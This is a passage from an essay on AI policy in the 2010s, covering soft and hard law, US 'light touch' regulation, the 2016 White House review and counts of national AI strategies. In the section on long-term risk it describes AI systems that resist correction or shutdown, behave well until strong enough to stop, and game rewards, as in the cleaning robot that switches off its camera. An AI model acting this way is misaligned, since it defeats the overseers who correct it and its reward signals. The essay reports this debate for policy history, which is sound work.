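# How AI policy was made in the 2010s: national strategies and the policy teams of AI laboratories

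## AI policy before 2016

AI policy covers government decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) and the work of people who try to shape them. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, an introduction to the field, the law professor Ryan Calo (2017) described AI as a set of techniques for approximating some aspect of human or animal cognition with machines. Researchers have worked on such techniques since the 1950s, and public worry about them is nearly as old, but governments were slow to respond. After winning the US presidency in 1960, John F. Kennedy declined to hold a conference on robots and labour, and later calls for a Federal Automation Commission were unsuccessful. Calo found no congressional hearings on AI before 2016.

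By early 2020, at least 50 countries, counting the European Union (EU) as one, had a national AI strategy or were preparing one, according to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. In *Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues (2022) call the political attention behind these strategies unprecedented for a new technology.

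### Policy, governance and two kinds of law

People who wrote about AI in the 2010s often used "policy" and "governance" interchangeably, and Ulnicane and colleagues found that official documents hardly ever defined governance. Governance is the broader term. Allan Dafoe, the head of an Oxford research centre on AI governance, included "norms, policies, institutions, and laws" under it in his talk *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (2019). It also covers a company's internal rules and an engineering society's technical standards. The seven principles for Google's AI work that its chief executive announced in June 2018 were governance, but they were not policy in the strict sense because no government had decided anything.

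Calo preferred "policy" to "governance" for a political reason. He argued that much of the academic literature on governance assumes that authority will or should pass from the state to other bodies. He pointed to the internet, where non-governmental organisations manage the address system and the technical standards. Since a handful of companies dominated AI, he thought that talk of governance would tacitly hand them responsibility that belonged to the state. He was right to warn that the choice of a word can settle a question before anyone has debated it. But "policy" alone would describe the 2010s incompletely, because companies and professional bodies wrote many of the rules that existed.

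Lawyers also distinguish hard law from soft law. Hard law is binding, and a court or regulator can enforce it. It usually takes the form of statutes, regulations and treaties. Gary Marchant's *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines soft law as instruments that set substantive expectations which governments cannot directly enforce, such as codes of conduct, private standards and statements of principle. The EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group wrote in 2019, were soft law, so companies faced no penalty for ignoring them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is hard law, and *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), traces its transparency and accountability requirements back to the guidelines.

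Soft law is quick to write, easy to revise when the technology changes and applicable across borders, because it needs no legislature and has no fixed jurisdiction. Marchant acknowledged that only the conscientious comply, that vague wording makes compliance hard to measure, and that a firm can adopt a code mainly to look as if it is dealing with a problem. He called soft law a second-best solution and looked for ways to give it some force from outside. For example, an insurer could refuse cover, or a funder a grant, to anyone who did not follow a given code.

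Very little AI policy existed before the middle of the 2010s. South Korea's government began work on a "robot ethics charter" in 2007 but never posted a final version online. A team at Arizona State University later counted 634 soft-law programmes on AI between 2001 and 2019. Tech Monitor reported that the team dated about 90% of them to 2017–2019.

### What drew governments in

The technical turning point came in 2012, at an annual contest for programs that label photographs. The winner was a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. All five of its guesses were wrong on 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. In January 2014 Google bought the British AI start-up DeepMind for an undisclosed price; the news report *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) gave outside estimates of $400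 million to $500 million. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at the board game Go, and Science News' *Year in review* (2016) counted the win among the events of the year.

Of the three, only AlphaGo drew an identifiable government reaction. Within days, President Park Geun-hye announced that South Korea would invest roughly $860 million in AI by 2020. Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover* quoted a statement that the country was lucky to have had its "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late. The 2012 result and the DeepMind purchase probably influenced governments indirectly, by showing companies and investors what neural networks could do. Ulnicane and colleagues add two later influences: the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that misused social media data to influence voters,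 and lobbying by international organisations, chiefly the OECD and the World Economic Forum, which put AI on the agenda of political leaders.

### The rules the United States had made for the internet

When American officials turned to AI, they already had a settled approach to new digital technology. Adam Thierer traced its origins in *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Governance in the Obama-Trump Years* (2020). From the late 1960s, the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, separated "basic" telephone service from "enhanced" services that ran on computers. It continued to regulate basic service as a monopoly and held that enhanced services were outside its authority. Congress kept a similar division in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which left the internet largely unregulated.

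The Clinton administration made this practice official policy. On 1 July 1997 the White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which set out five principles. The private sector should lead, and governments should encourage industry to regulate itself wherever appropriate. Governments should avoid undue restrictions on online trade. Any necessary laws should be "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple". Officials should not assume that sixty years of rules for telephones, radio and television would fit the internet, and they should treat electronic commerce as a global market. The main argument for restraint was that business models changed so fast that a regulation would probably be out of date by the time a government enacted it, especially if it named a particular technology.

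The administration's doctrine accepted that governments might have to act to ensure competition, prevent fraud, and protect privacy and intellectual property. The White House's *Memorandum on Electronic Commerce* (1997), which told every federal department to follow the principles, treated copyright and privacy differently. In it, President Clinton asked for a new copyright treaty to be ratified within twelve months. For privacy he set the same deadline, but asked officials to encourage industry and privacy groups to write codes of conduct. Copyright holders were to be protected by hard law, while internet users were to rely mostly on soft law. "Self-regulation" therefore described the treatment of some interests and not others, which is relevant to debates about AI that use the same term.

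In a later progress report, the Clinton administration called its own principles "durable", and this self-assessment proved right. Agencies came to rely on guidance documents, workshops and multistakeholder processes, in which companies, civil society and officials deliberate together, and they continued to do so after the administration ended.

The argument that technology changes too fast for legislation also lasted. Marchant applied it to AI in 2019, calling it the "pacing problem", and quoted witnesses who had told Britain's House of Lords in 2018 that detailed legislation could be almost out of date when it was enacted. This is a good argument against rules that specify how a technology must work, but it has much less force against general duties, such as a ban on discrimination or liability for harm, which still apply when the software changes. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation,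 which has applied since 2018, is general in this way. It regulates the handling of personal data by whatever means, and it covers many AI systems, though it was not written for them.

### The "light touch" under Obama and Trump

Thierer argues that the Obama and Trump administrations both applied the internet model to AI. He distinguishes regulatory policy, which sets limits on a technology, from industrial policy, which promotes it through measures such as funding and training. In his account, both administrations made very little regulatory policy for AI and a moderate amount of industrial policy.

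In a 2016 interview with *Wired*, President Obama said that early in a technology "a thousand flowers should bloom" and that government should add a relatively light touch while investing heavily in research. In May 2016 the White House set up a subcommittee to coordinate work on AI across more than 20 federal agencies and offices. Its charter provided for advice from private-sector groups. In October the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reported that expert commenters advised against broad regulation at that time.

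The statements became blunter under Trump. In February 2019 he ordered agencies, by executive order, to promote AI and reduce barriers to its use. In draft guidance in January 2020, his administration told them to "avoid regulatory or non-regulatory actions that needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth", and recommended pilot programmes and voluntary standards in place of rules. The administration also proposed to double federal research spending on AI and quantum computing, while announcing cuts at the National Science Foundation and at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurement and technical standards.

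Driverless cars are an example of this approach. Obama's Department of Transportation considered requiring approval before these cars could be sold, but took no formal step towards doing so. From 2016 the department issued guidance instead, publishing version 4.0 in January 2020. Thierer writes that these documents read more like friendly advice than restrictions developers need to fear.

Thierer approves of all this. He was then a senior research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, and he called internet companies "born free" and older industries "born in regulatory captivity". His description of the documents is nonetheless sound, and others read them the same way at the time. The American Action Forum, a think tank that shares his preferences, was relieved that the White House reports of 2016 did not call for broad regulation.

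The documents do not establish that restraint was always a choice. Thierer himself describes a Congress so slow that it had become a "non-actor" in technology policy, so the absence of a law does not show that Congress decided against one. He also records Obama's qualification, often left out of summaries, that government "needs to be involved a little bit more" as a technology matures. Obama, at least, was recommending a light touch in 2016 for an early stage of the technology. His remark does not show what he would have done with a mature industry, and the Trump administration did not treat the restraint as temporary.

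Thierer contrasts the American approach with those of China and the EU. The Chinese state steered money and firms towards national goals, and let companies experiment so long as they served those goals. The EU regulated earlier and more, and in a February 2020 white paper the European Commission proposed that some high-risk systems should have to pass an assessment before deployment.

### Who took part

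Both government offices and AI laboratories took part in AI policy. The government offices included the White House science office and Japan's economy ministry, which announced a Robotics Policy Office in July 2015. The laboratories had the technical knowledge, and most belonged to large firms. In 2017 Calo named seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and China's Baidu, whose AI capabilities seemed far ahead of everyone else's.

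University centres supplied much of the analysis. Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI published *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda in which engineers would study how to build AI safely and Dafoe's field would study the institutions in which people build and use it. Campaign groups pressed for particular protections. *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a notice from the American privacy organisation EPIC, highlighted the government's statement that AI systems must be "open, transparent, and understandable". The American Action Forum was much more interested in the absence of regulation.

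Outside funders supported many of these people. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy funded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that opened at Georgetown University in January 2019. The Charles Koch Foundation funded a project that produced a set of papers on soft law for AI, according to the introduction to those papers (Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael, 2021). Koch has long supported less regulation. Calo disclosed that a laboratory he co-directed received money from Microsoft. Readers of the period's literature have reason to check who paid for it, though the funding doesn't make the work wrong.

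### Timeline, 2009–2020

Most of the dates from 2017 onwards appear in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI policy*, an online chronology.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2009 | The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, convenes a panel on AI's long-term future |
| 2012 | A neural network wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin |
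| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind |
| July 2015 | Japan's economy ministry announces a Robotics Policy Office |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, and South Korea announces a large investment in AI |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* |
| 2017 | Canada launches a national AI strategy, the first by most counts |
| July 2017 | China's State Council publishes a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 |
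| April 2018 | The European Commission publishes its AI strategy |
| February 2019 | President Trump signs the executive order on American leadership in AI |
| February 2019 | The laboratory OpenAI announces its language model GPT-2 and withholds the full version |
| May 2019 | The OECD adopts principles on AI |
| June 2020 | Governments launch the Global Partnership on AI, with a secretariat at the OECD |

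## Long-term risk and the White House review of 2016

The fear that machines could outthink people and escape their control is nearly as old as AI research. In the 1960s the British statistician I. J. Good took an estimate of the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the British economy, 100 thousand million pounds, and suggested that an "ultraintelligent machine" might be worth a million times as much. But he added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the effect might be a loss. For decades afterwards AI researchers mostly left such questions to futurists and novelists. Some began to work on them from 2008, and in the summer of 2016 the White House asked the public for advice on them.

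### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, commissioned a panel to study AI's long-term future while he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). AAAI asked the panelists to separate realistic public fears about AI from unfounded ones, and to consider both guidelines for research and policies that might constrain autonomous systems. After several months of email and telephone calls, they met at the end of February 2009 at Asilomar in California. The organisers chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA.

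The panel's chairs thought the parallel was limited. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, pointed out that the biologists had met during a moratorium on their own research, after a sudden advance. AI had progressed gradually, and its researchers were openly disappointed by the pace. The panel was sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and of any large-scale loss of control. It suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". One group of panelists listed some of these, including protecting privacy, building machines that can explain their reasoning, and stopping criminals or hostile governments from using AI to make better malicious software. Another group considered legal liability and the ethics of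 machines that simulate emotion.

The panelists still wanted more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems. Some also wanted a proper definition of "intelligence explosion", so that someone could estimate how likely one was. Seven years later the White House reached much the same position, that long-term fears deserved some research but policy should focus on present problems.

The panel was calm because AI was progressing slowly, but progress then sped up. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalled that the warnings in 2009 had come from outside AI and that the panelists had found them too alarmist. He reported that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was "starting to work (finally!)". The image-recognition result of 2012 came during this period.

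### From *Superintelligence* to a cleaning robot

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. He argued that an AI system could be very good at achieving goals without having goals that people would approve of, and that almost any goal would give a capable system reasons to keep running, gather resources and stop people from changing the goal. A system with a slightly wrong goal might therefore resist correction, and it might behave well until it was strong enough to stop doing so. If that is right, people have to work out how to control such a system before they build it, because they may not get a second attempt. Critics doubted that real AI systems would pursue single fixed goals, or improve so suddenly that nobody could correct them in time.

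In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, brought together AI researchers and people who shared Bostrom's worry at a conference in Puerto Rico. The conference led to an open letter, accompanied by a list of research priorities, that called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". The letter did not ask for regulation or a halt. Thousands of people signed it, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and leading figures in AI. Musk also paid for a first round of research grants.

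"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a June 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and five colleagues from Google, OpenAI and two Californian universities, made the worry easier for engineers to accept. Its running example is a robot that cleans offices and homes. The robot might knock over a vase to cross the room faster. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own camera. It cannot ask its owner about every object it is about to throw away, so it has to learn from rare checks. It should experiment with mopping techniques, but never by putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Habits it learned on a factory floor may be dangerous in an office.

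Readers could see that these problems were real without believing in superintelligence, so the paper was useful to both sides of the argument. People who worried about the distant future could treat the robot as a small model of what they feared, and others could treat it as an ordinary engineering problem. Several respondents to the White House, including Google, cited the paper with approval.

### The concern with fairness and accountability

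Other researchers were studying harm that AI and simpler statistical software were already doing. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of a commercial tool, used by some American judges, that scored criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. That summer the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton told the White House about ProPublica's finding that the tool wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals twice as often as white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants as low-risk twice as often as black defendants.

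A program can treat a minority unfairly without anyone intending it. The National Science and Technology Council illustrated this with an example borrowed from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. Suppose a company trains a program to spot false names among its customers. The program learns that a first name that appears only once in the data is more likely to be false, which is true across the whole population. But members of an ethnic minority with its own first names may also have names that appear only once, because the group is small, so the program will wrongly flag them more often. This can happen even if the data represent the population perfectly and the developers have no prejudice.

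As part of the 2016 review, the White House science office and the National Economic Council held a symposium with New York University in New York on 7 July. The AI Now Institute, a research centre that grew out of the event, counts it as the first of its annual symposia. About 100 experts discussed inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare in private during the day, then joined a public evening of talks. Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, said at the symposium that his biggest worry about AI was that "we do not have enough of it".

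The concern about superintelligence rested on an argument about systems that did not exist, while people worried about fairness could point to court records and a named product that a government was buying. Officials could act on fairness straight away. The council recommended that federal agencies take extra care over the fairness of systems that help make decisions about individuals, and that they review the terms of grants to state and local governments that pay for such systems.

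### The review, from May to October 2016

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) announced the review at the beginning of May 2016. It had two parts that ran side by side. Inside government, the new subcommittee on machine learning and AI was to follow the state of the art and watch for "technology milestones" in agencies, in companies and abroad. For the public, OSTP and its partners held workshops around the country:

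- Seattle, 24 May: law and governance
- Washington, 7 June: AI for social good
- Palo Alto, 23 June: emerging topics, at a summit on entrepreneurship
- Pittsburgh, 28 June: technology, safety and control
- New York, 7 July: social and economic impacts

More than 2,000 people attended in person, and more than 3,500 watched the Washington workshop online. Amodei spoke in Pittsburgh about "Concrete Problems".

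In late June OSTP (2016) also published a request for information, the usual way for an American agency to ask the public for written comments. Respondents had less than four weeks, until 22 July, to answer questions on eleven topics, including legal implications, safety, training data and prizes. On 6 September Felten and Lyons (2016), the two OSTP officials who ran the exercise, released the 161 responses, which came from individuals, academics, non-profit organisations and companies.

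The council published two documents in October. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* surveyed the field and made 23 recommendations. The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* set priorities for federal research money and made the safety and security of AI systems one of its seven strategies. A report on automation and jobs followed in December.

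### What the respondents asked for

The long, unedited compilation that OSTP published shows how differently people understood the long-term worry. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents American businesses, traced "hypothetical fears of rogue AI" to the idea that machines could acquire a will and consciousness of their own. The Chamber thought these fears rested on a misunderstanding of what AI is. It warned that such misconceptions made "reckless regulatory decisions" more likely, and maintained that existing laws covered AI well.

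The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that had worked on the control of advanced AI for longer than almost anyone, denied holding the view that the Chamber attacked. Its director, Nate Soares, wrote that researchers' worries had little to do with Hollywood's machines that wake up and rebel. They were concerned that a system might pursue its programmed goals "all too well" when those goals did not match what people had intended. A system would not need to be conscious to do this, and the cleaning robot that switches off its camera is a small example.

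Bostrom's institute asked the government to fund technical safety research and named four topics as ready to start: supervising systems when human feedback is rare, ensuring that they do not resist interruption, preventing them from exploiting loopholes in their objectives, and inferring what people want from how they behave. OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory less than a year old, made a similar request in gentler terms. Its researcher Ian Goodfellow wrote that "over the very long term" AI systems would have to learn their users' values, and that public funding could help researchers start early instead of reacting to serious problems later. OpenAI's leaders took their case to Congress later that year.

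AAAI was sceptical of superintelligence and wrote that most AI researchers were too. It said that recent successes at narrow tasks had given people a false impression of general intelligence. The Future of Humanity Institute listed prominent experts who shared its concern about superintelligence, including two founders of DeepMind and the research director of OpenAI. Neither organisation gave a count, but both statements can be true, since most researchers in a field may doubt what some of its leading members believe.

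Respondents' views on superintelligence did not predict their views on regulation. The Future of Humanity Institute called regulation based on long-term fears "extremely premature and undesirable", because current systems were not nearly powerful enough to threaten society. MIRI also recommended against broad regulation, as did the Chamber and the Niskanen Center, a think tank which wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". Of the main respondents on safety, the sceptics at AAAI asked for the most regulation. They wanted legislatures to pass reasonable statutes, field by field, on responsibility for AI systems' decisions. They also wanted the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, and gave high-speed financial trading as an example of a dangerous race. DeepMind asked for a treaty banning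 weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control.

The people most worried about advanced AI asked the White House mainly for research money and encouragement to cooperate. Hardly anyone with standing in the field had demanded controls on advanced AI, so officials were not overruling such a demand in the council's report.

### The "same policies" argument

The council had to say something about superintelligence, and it did so in about a page. Its argument runs as follows:

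1. General AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, is at least decades away.
2. The best way to prepare for the distant risks is to work on present ones, such as security, privacy and safety, while funding research on longer-term capabilities.
3. In the near and medium term, the government should therefore adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears are justified.
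4. So long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

The argument appealed to officials because if both sides of a dispute support the same action, nobody has to decide who is right. It was also fairer to the worried side than the Chamber had been, since it allowed that the fears might be correct. But it succeeds only if its premises are true.

The council concluded that general AI was decades away, relying on the "current consensus of the private-sector expert community". In the cover letter, two senior officials called human-level AI "very unlikely" within 20 years. The report's own evidence does not support that much confidence. It cites a survey by Bostrom and a colleague in which half of the respondents gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040, only four years after the official forecast ended. The survey was also weak evidence, since only about 170 people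 replied and some of them came from conferences on general AI. The council's footnotes also report that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead had rarely beaten a coin toss. This should have weakened the council's own 20-year forecast as much as anyone else's, and a fair summary in 2016 would have been that nobody knew when human-level AI would arrive.

The premise that work on present risks builds capacity for later ones largely holds. An agency that hires engineers to check the safety of driverless cars will have engineers when stranger systems arrive, and the problems of the cleaning robot probably do recur in more capable systems. But some problems have no small version to practise on. A program that scores defendants has no reason to resist being switched off, so nobody learns how to interrupt a system that does resist by auditing it for bias. Andrew Critch of MIRI made a related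 point in his submission, arguing that building something to see what happens is often the quickest approach in machine learning, but works well only until a system is clever enough to find ways around its constraints. He wanted scientists to learn from computer security, where people routinely attack their own systems to find the weaknesses first.

The weakest premise, on which the conclusion depends, is that the right policies are the same whether or not the long-term fears are justified. It fails for measures that take a long time to prepare. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told OSTP that the government had to act quickly because processes, standards and skills all take time to change. It was thinking of AI in general, but the point applies with more force to risks that are further off and harder to reverse. Governments had discussed autonomous weapons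 at the United Nations since 2014, and two years later the council admitted in the report that they still had no common understanding of what such weapons were. If talks on general AI would move as slowly, a government that took the fears seriously in 2016 would have begun them then, while one that did not would have waited.

Some measures apply only to the most advanced developers and are worth adopting only if someone may soon build dangerously capable systems, so a government's policy on them depends on whether it believes that fear. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed one in his response to the review. He wanted developers to disclose the purpose and workings of all advanced AI systems. Because he recognized that some would hide theirs, he also asked for research on how to detect powerful systems from outside by their use of energy, computer chips and network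 capacity. This kind of detection would not help with software that gives biased advice to judges, which can run on an ordinary office computer. Duties to report very large training projects, to let outsiders test a system before its release or to guard it against theft by a foreign intelligence service would likewise do little for privacy or fairness, and they would fall on a handful of companies.

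The council's chapter on regulation focuses on products, mainly cars and drones, that each already had a regulator. A general AI system does not fall within any one regulator's field.

No one in 2016 could have written a sensible law for advanced AI developers. There was no agreed way to measure how capable a system was, and a clumsy rule might have discredited the idea of regulation. The council's premise that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not long-term fears were justified was therefore roughly right about binding rules at the time. It was wrong about preparation, which includes diplomacy, expertise in government, research on detection, and funding for safety research. One respondent wanted at least 5% of AI funding to go to safety and related work, but the council's recommendations set no share. Even if the policies were almost the same in kind,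 the difference in scale could have been very large.

### The forecast ten years later

The 20 years run until October 2036, so the forecast has not yet failed, but the reasons given for it no longer hold. The council wrote that attempts to reach general AI by expanding narrow systems had made "little headway" over many decades, and that each application seemed to need its own methods. The systems of late 2026 grew out of a narrow task, predicting the next word of a text, and a single model now writes software, translates between dozens of languages and proves theorems.

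Researchers at the 2016 workshops had suggested how the government might recognise that general AI was approaching. One sign was a system that could apply what it had learned from translating English into Spanish to translating Chinese into French, or to writing poetry in Russian. Language models passed that point years ago. Another was a single method that did the work of several, and today's models largely fit that description. A third was success at broader and less structured tasks, for which the council's example was a robot as good as a person at all routine housecleaning. Housecleaning requires physical skill as well as intelligence, but models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

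These signs do not settle whether general AI has arrived, because the council defined it as performing at a person's level across the full range of cognitive tasks. But nobody could now call its arrival by 2036 "very unlikely" for the reasons the council gave.

### Watching for milestones

Alongside its forecast, the council recommended that the subcommittee track milestones and report regularly to senior officials, that the government watch progress in other countries, and that companies keep the government informed, including about milestones they expected to reach soon. It also recommended steady growth in spending on basic and long-term research, which private firms tend to neglect.

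President Obama put the idea more casually in an interview with *Wired* that October, which MIRI quoted at length. He said he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats, but that there was "some prudence" in thinking about benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching. If people could see it coming over three or five decades, he said, their children or grandchildren would be able to "figure it out".

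Monitoring was the best part of the council's answer, because it would have worked even if the forecast was wrong. But it depended on companies to volunteer what they knew, and the council itself warned that competition might make laboratories more secretive. Also, none of the 23 recommendations covers what to do when a milestone is reached. Early warning helps only if it leaves enough time to prepare, and Obama assumed in his remark that there would be decades.

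Parts of the 2016 effort continued under the next president. NITRD (2018), the programme that coordinates federal research on computing, still listed the subcommittee two years later, when it invited comments on the research plan. The 2019 update kept most of the plan and added an eighth strategy, on partnerships between the government and private organisations, according to *Trends in Responses to the RFI* (National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2020).

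### What the researchers thought they had gained

A week after the report came out, MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* called the result "very promising". The institute was glad that the White House had substantively discussed general AI's effect on society. It found the recommendations on the subject reasonable and expected them to encourage deeper conversation among researchers. It highlighted the sentence about investing in research on longer-term capabilities, and noted that the council had discussed "Concrete Problems" and cited a MIRI paper on the history of AI predictions.

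This satisfaction makes sense given what MIRI had asked for. MIRI had wanted no broad regulation, and the council proposed none. It had also wanted official recognition that the problem was a technical one that serious people studied, and it got that. It did less well on funding, since no recommendation in the main report set aside money for research on controlling advanced AI. The council asked AI professionals and safety engineers to build a mature discipline of AI safety engineering together, which was closer to AAAI's request than to MIRI's or the Oxford institute's.

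In 2009 a panel of AI researchers meeting at Asilomar had proposed reassuring the public. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought researchers there again, and they agreed on 23 principles for AI. Some cover present concerns such as privacy, the transparency of failures and the use of AI in courts. The last group covers longer-term issues, and includes avoiding strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, because there is no consensus on them, and planning for catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact. The principles are not binding, and their wording is loose enough that people with very different views could sign them. But they covered both fairness and catastrophe, and they treated the date of advanced AI as unknown, whereas the White House had treated it as distant.

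### Near-term against long-term

Many people in the field continued to sort themselves into two camps. The near-term camp worried that talk of superintelligence drew attention away from workers, defendants and patients whom AI was already affecting, while the long-term camp worried that governments would spend all their effort on familiar problems and have nothing ready for the largest one. The council's wording encouraged the division by weighing "long-term concerns" against "current policy" as if they were separate subjects.

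By 2019 some of those who had drawn a line between short-term and long-term AI policy regretted it. Miles Brundage, a researcher on OpenAI's policy team, called the distinction "super overblown" in *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances*, a podcast interview by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He admitted that he had spread it himself in an earlier article for the organisation. He argued that the two communities faced similar questions about what researchers should publish, what role governments should play, and how to stop competitors from acting against their common interest. The same people would probably have to answer those questions, perhaps by the same steps, such as building connections between laboratories and managing access to computing power. Brundage thought the distinction came from an overconfident belief that AI would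 not matter much until it suddenly mattered enormously, and he saw growing evidence that change would be more gradual.

Brundage and the council both began from an overlap between present and future problems. The council took this as a reason to leave long-term concerns aside, but Brundage argued for starting on measures that serve both. His argument is better because, if change is gradual, the "long term" begins with the next model, and a government cannot wait for a clear signal before preparing.

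The overlap is still only partial. Brundage claimed "at least some points of agreement", and his examples were publication, computing power and relations between laboratories. Those examples don't include what a defendant needs to challenge a risk score, which is access to the reasons behind the score and a judge who is free to ignore it.

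## What counts as a national AI strategy, and what the first ones said

In 2016 the White House published reports that described AI and recommended actions. In 2017 governments began to publish plans that set national goals, put a body in charge and sometimes included a budget and dates. Writers on AI policy call these plans national AI strategies. The term usually means a government document specifically about AI that covers the whole country, but people who count strategies apply it differently, so one count for the end of 2020 is 32 and another is 49.

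### Two definitions and two counts

The figure of 32 comes from the AI Index, an annual compilation of data on AI published at Stanford University. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* counted policy documents that state the aims of supporting the development of AI and making the most of its benefits for society. It left out broader digital or innovation strategies that do not focus mainly on AI, such as Brazil's E-Digital Strategy.

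Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched 205 states and found that 49 had a strategy by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025. They counted any document that is strictly about AI and covers the entire country, whatever its aims and whether it is called a "strategy", "action plan" or "policy framework". They too left out digital strategies, along with plans for one sector or one part of government, such as Canada's AI strategy for its federal civil service.

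These definitions alone cannot explain a gap of 17, because nearly all the early strategies were nationwide plans to promote AI, which meet both definitions.

Much of the gap probably comes from drafts. The AI Index listed another 22 countries as still developing a strategy. Among them, Italy and Poland already had drafts open for public consultation, Austria had published an official report, and Bulgaria and Ukraine had published concept papers. Faveri and Bhasin list all five as having strategies, but their list gives no dates, so some may be on it because of a later document. Omissions probably account for some of the rest. Denmark and Belgium are missing from the 32, yet both appear in a table of human rights in national strategies in the same chapter of the AI Index. The 32 also include the EU, which leaves 31 countries.

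Two more counts from the same year are lower still. *Steering the governance of artificial intelligence* (Radu, 2021), an internet governance researcher's comparison of early strategies, counts 17 countries already carrying out a strategy. An evaluation by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED, 2022), the federal department in charge of the Canadian strategy, cited a count of 27 countries and the EU.

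| Source | Date | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radu | 2020 | 17 | Countries already carrying out a strategy |
| ISED | January 2020 | 28 | 27 countries and the EU with a finished strategy |
| AI Index | December 2020 | 32 | Published strategies, including the EU's |
| Faveri and Bhasin | End of 2020 | 49 | Countries with any nationwide document strictly about AI |

### Was Canada first?

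The AI Index calls Canada's strategy of March 2017 the world's first, and Faveri and Bhasin write that it is widely regarded as such. Whether it was the first depends on how one classifies several borderline cases.

The US government had published its *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* five months earlier. It covered the whole country and was solely about AI. The best reason to leave it out is that it dealt only with research, and Faveri and Bhasin exclude plans for a single sector. But Canada's programme was also a research programme, which paid for professors, students and institutes in three cities, so a rule that excludes the American plan should exclude Canada's too.

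The Chinese government also published an earlier plan, in May 2016, which the Georgetown think tank CSET translated as *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. Officials wrote it to carry out part of "Internet+", a wider campaign for innovation and new businesses built on the internet. One could therefore class it as part of a digital strategy, but its subject was AI and it covered the whole country. Radu also dates a South Korean strategy to 2016 and sets it apart as "sector-specific".

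Japan's Strategic Council for AI Technology published a roadmap in the same month as Canada's announcement. In its three phases, service industries would start using data and AI, then public use would spread, and finally the separate fields would merge into one "ecosystem". The AI Index counts the roadmap as a 2017 strategy. Faveri and Bhasin name only Canada, China and Finland for that year, so they seem to have dated Japan's strategy by a later document.

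In October 2017 two outside experts published a review of the AI industry for the British government, and in April 2018 the government published an AI Sector Deal that acted on much of it. The review was advice and did not commit the government to anything, so the AI Index reasonably counts the Sector Deal instead. But the Sector Deal was an agreement with one industry under a general industrial strategy. A strict reading of Faveri and Bhasin's rule against sector plans would exclude it, and Britain would then have had no national AI strategy until it published one under that name in 2021.

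For the United States, the AI Index counts the executive order of February 2019, in which President Trump launched the American AI Initiative, rather than the 2016 plan. An executive order binds federal agencies, so it has more legal force than most strategies. But this one was less detailed than most, and the AI Index criticized it for having no timeline and leaving open whether there would be any additional research effort. The choice of document determines whether the United States had a strategy before Canada or almost two years after it.

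Canada comes first under a narrower test, as the first government to announce something it called a national AI strategy and to put new money behind it. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), the non-profit that ran the programme, calls Canada the first country to announce a "federally-funded" strategy and says this prompted many other nations to follow, in a passage that ISED repeats. The claim about funding is defensible, but the claim about influence is doubtful for the earliest of those nations, since China's government had published an AI plan ten months before Canada's announcement and Japan's council finished its roadmap within days or weeks of it.

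### Canada

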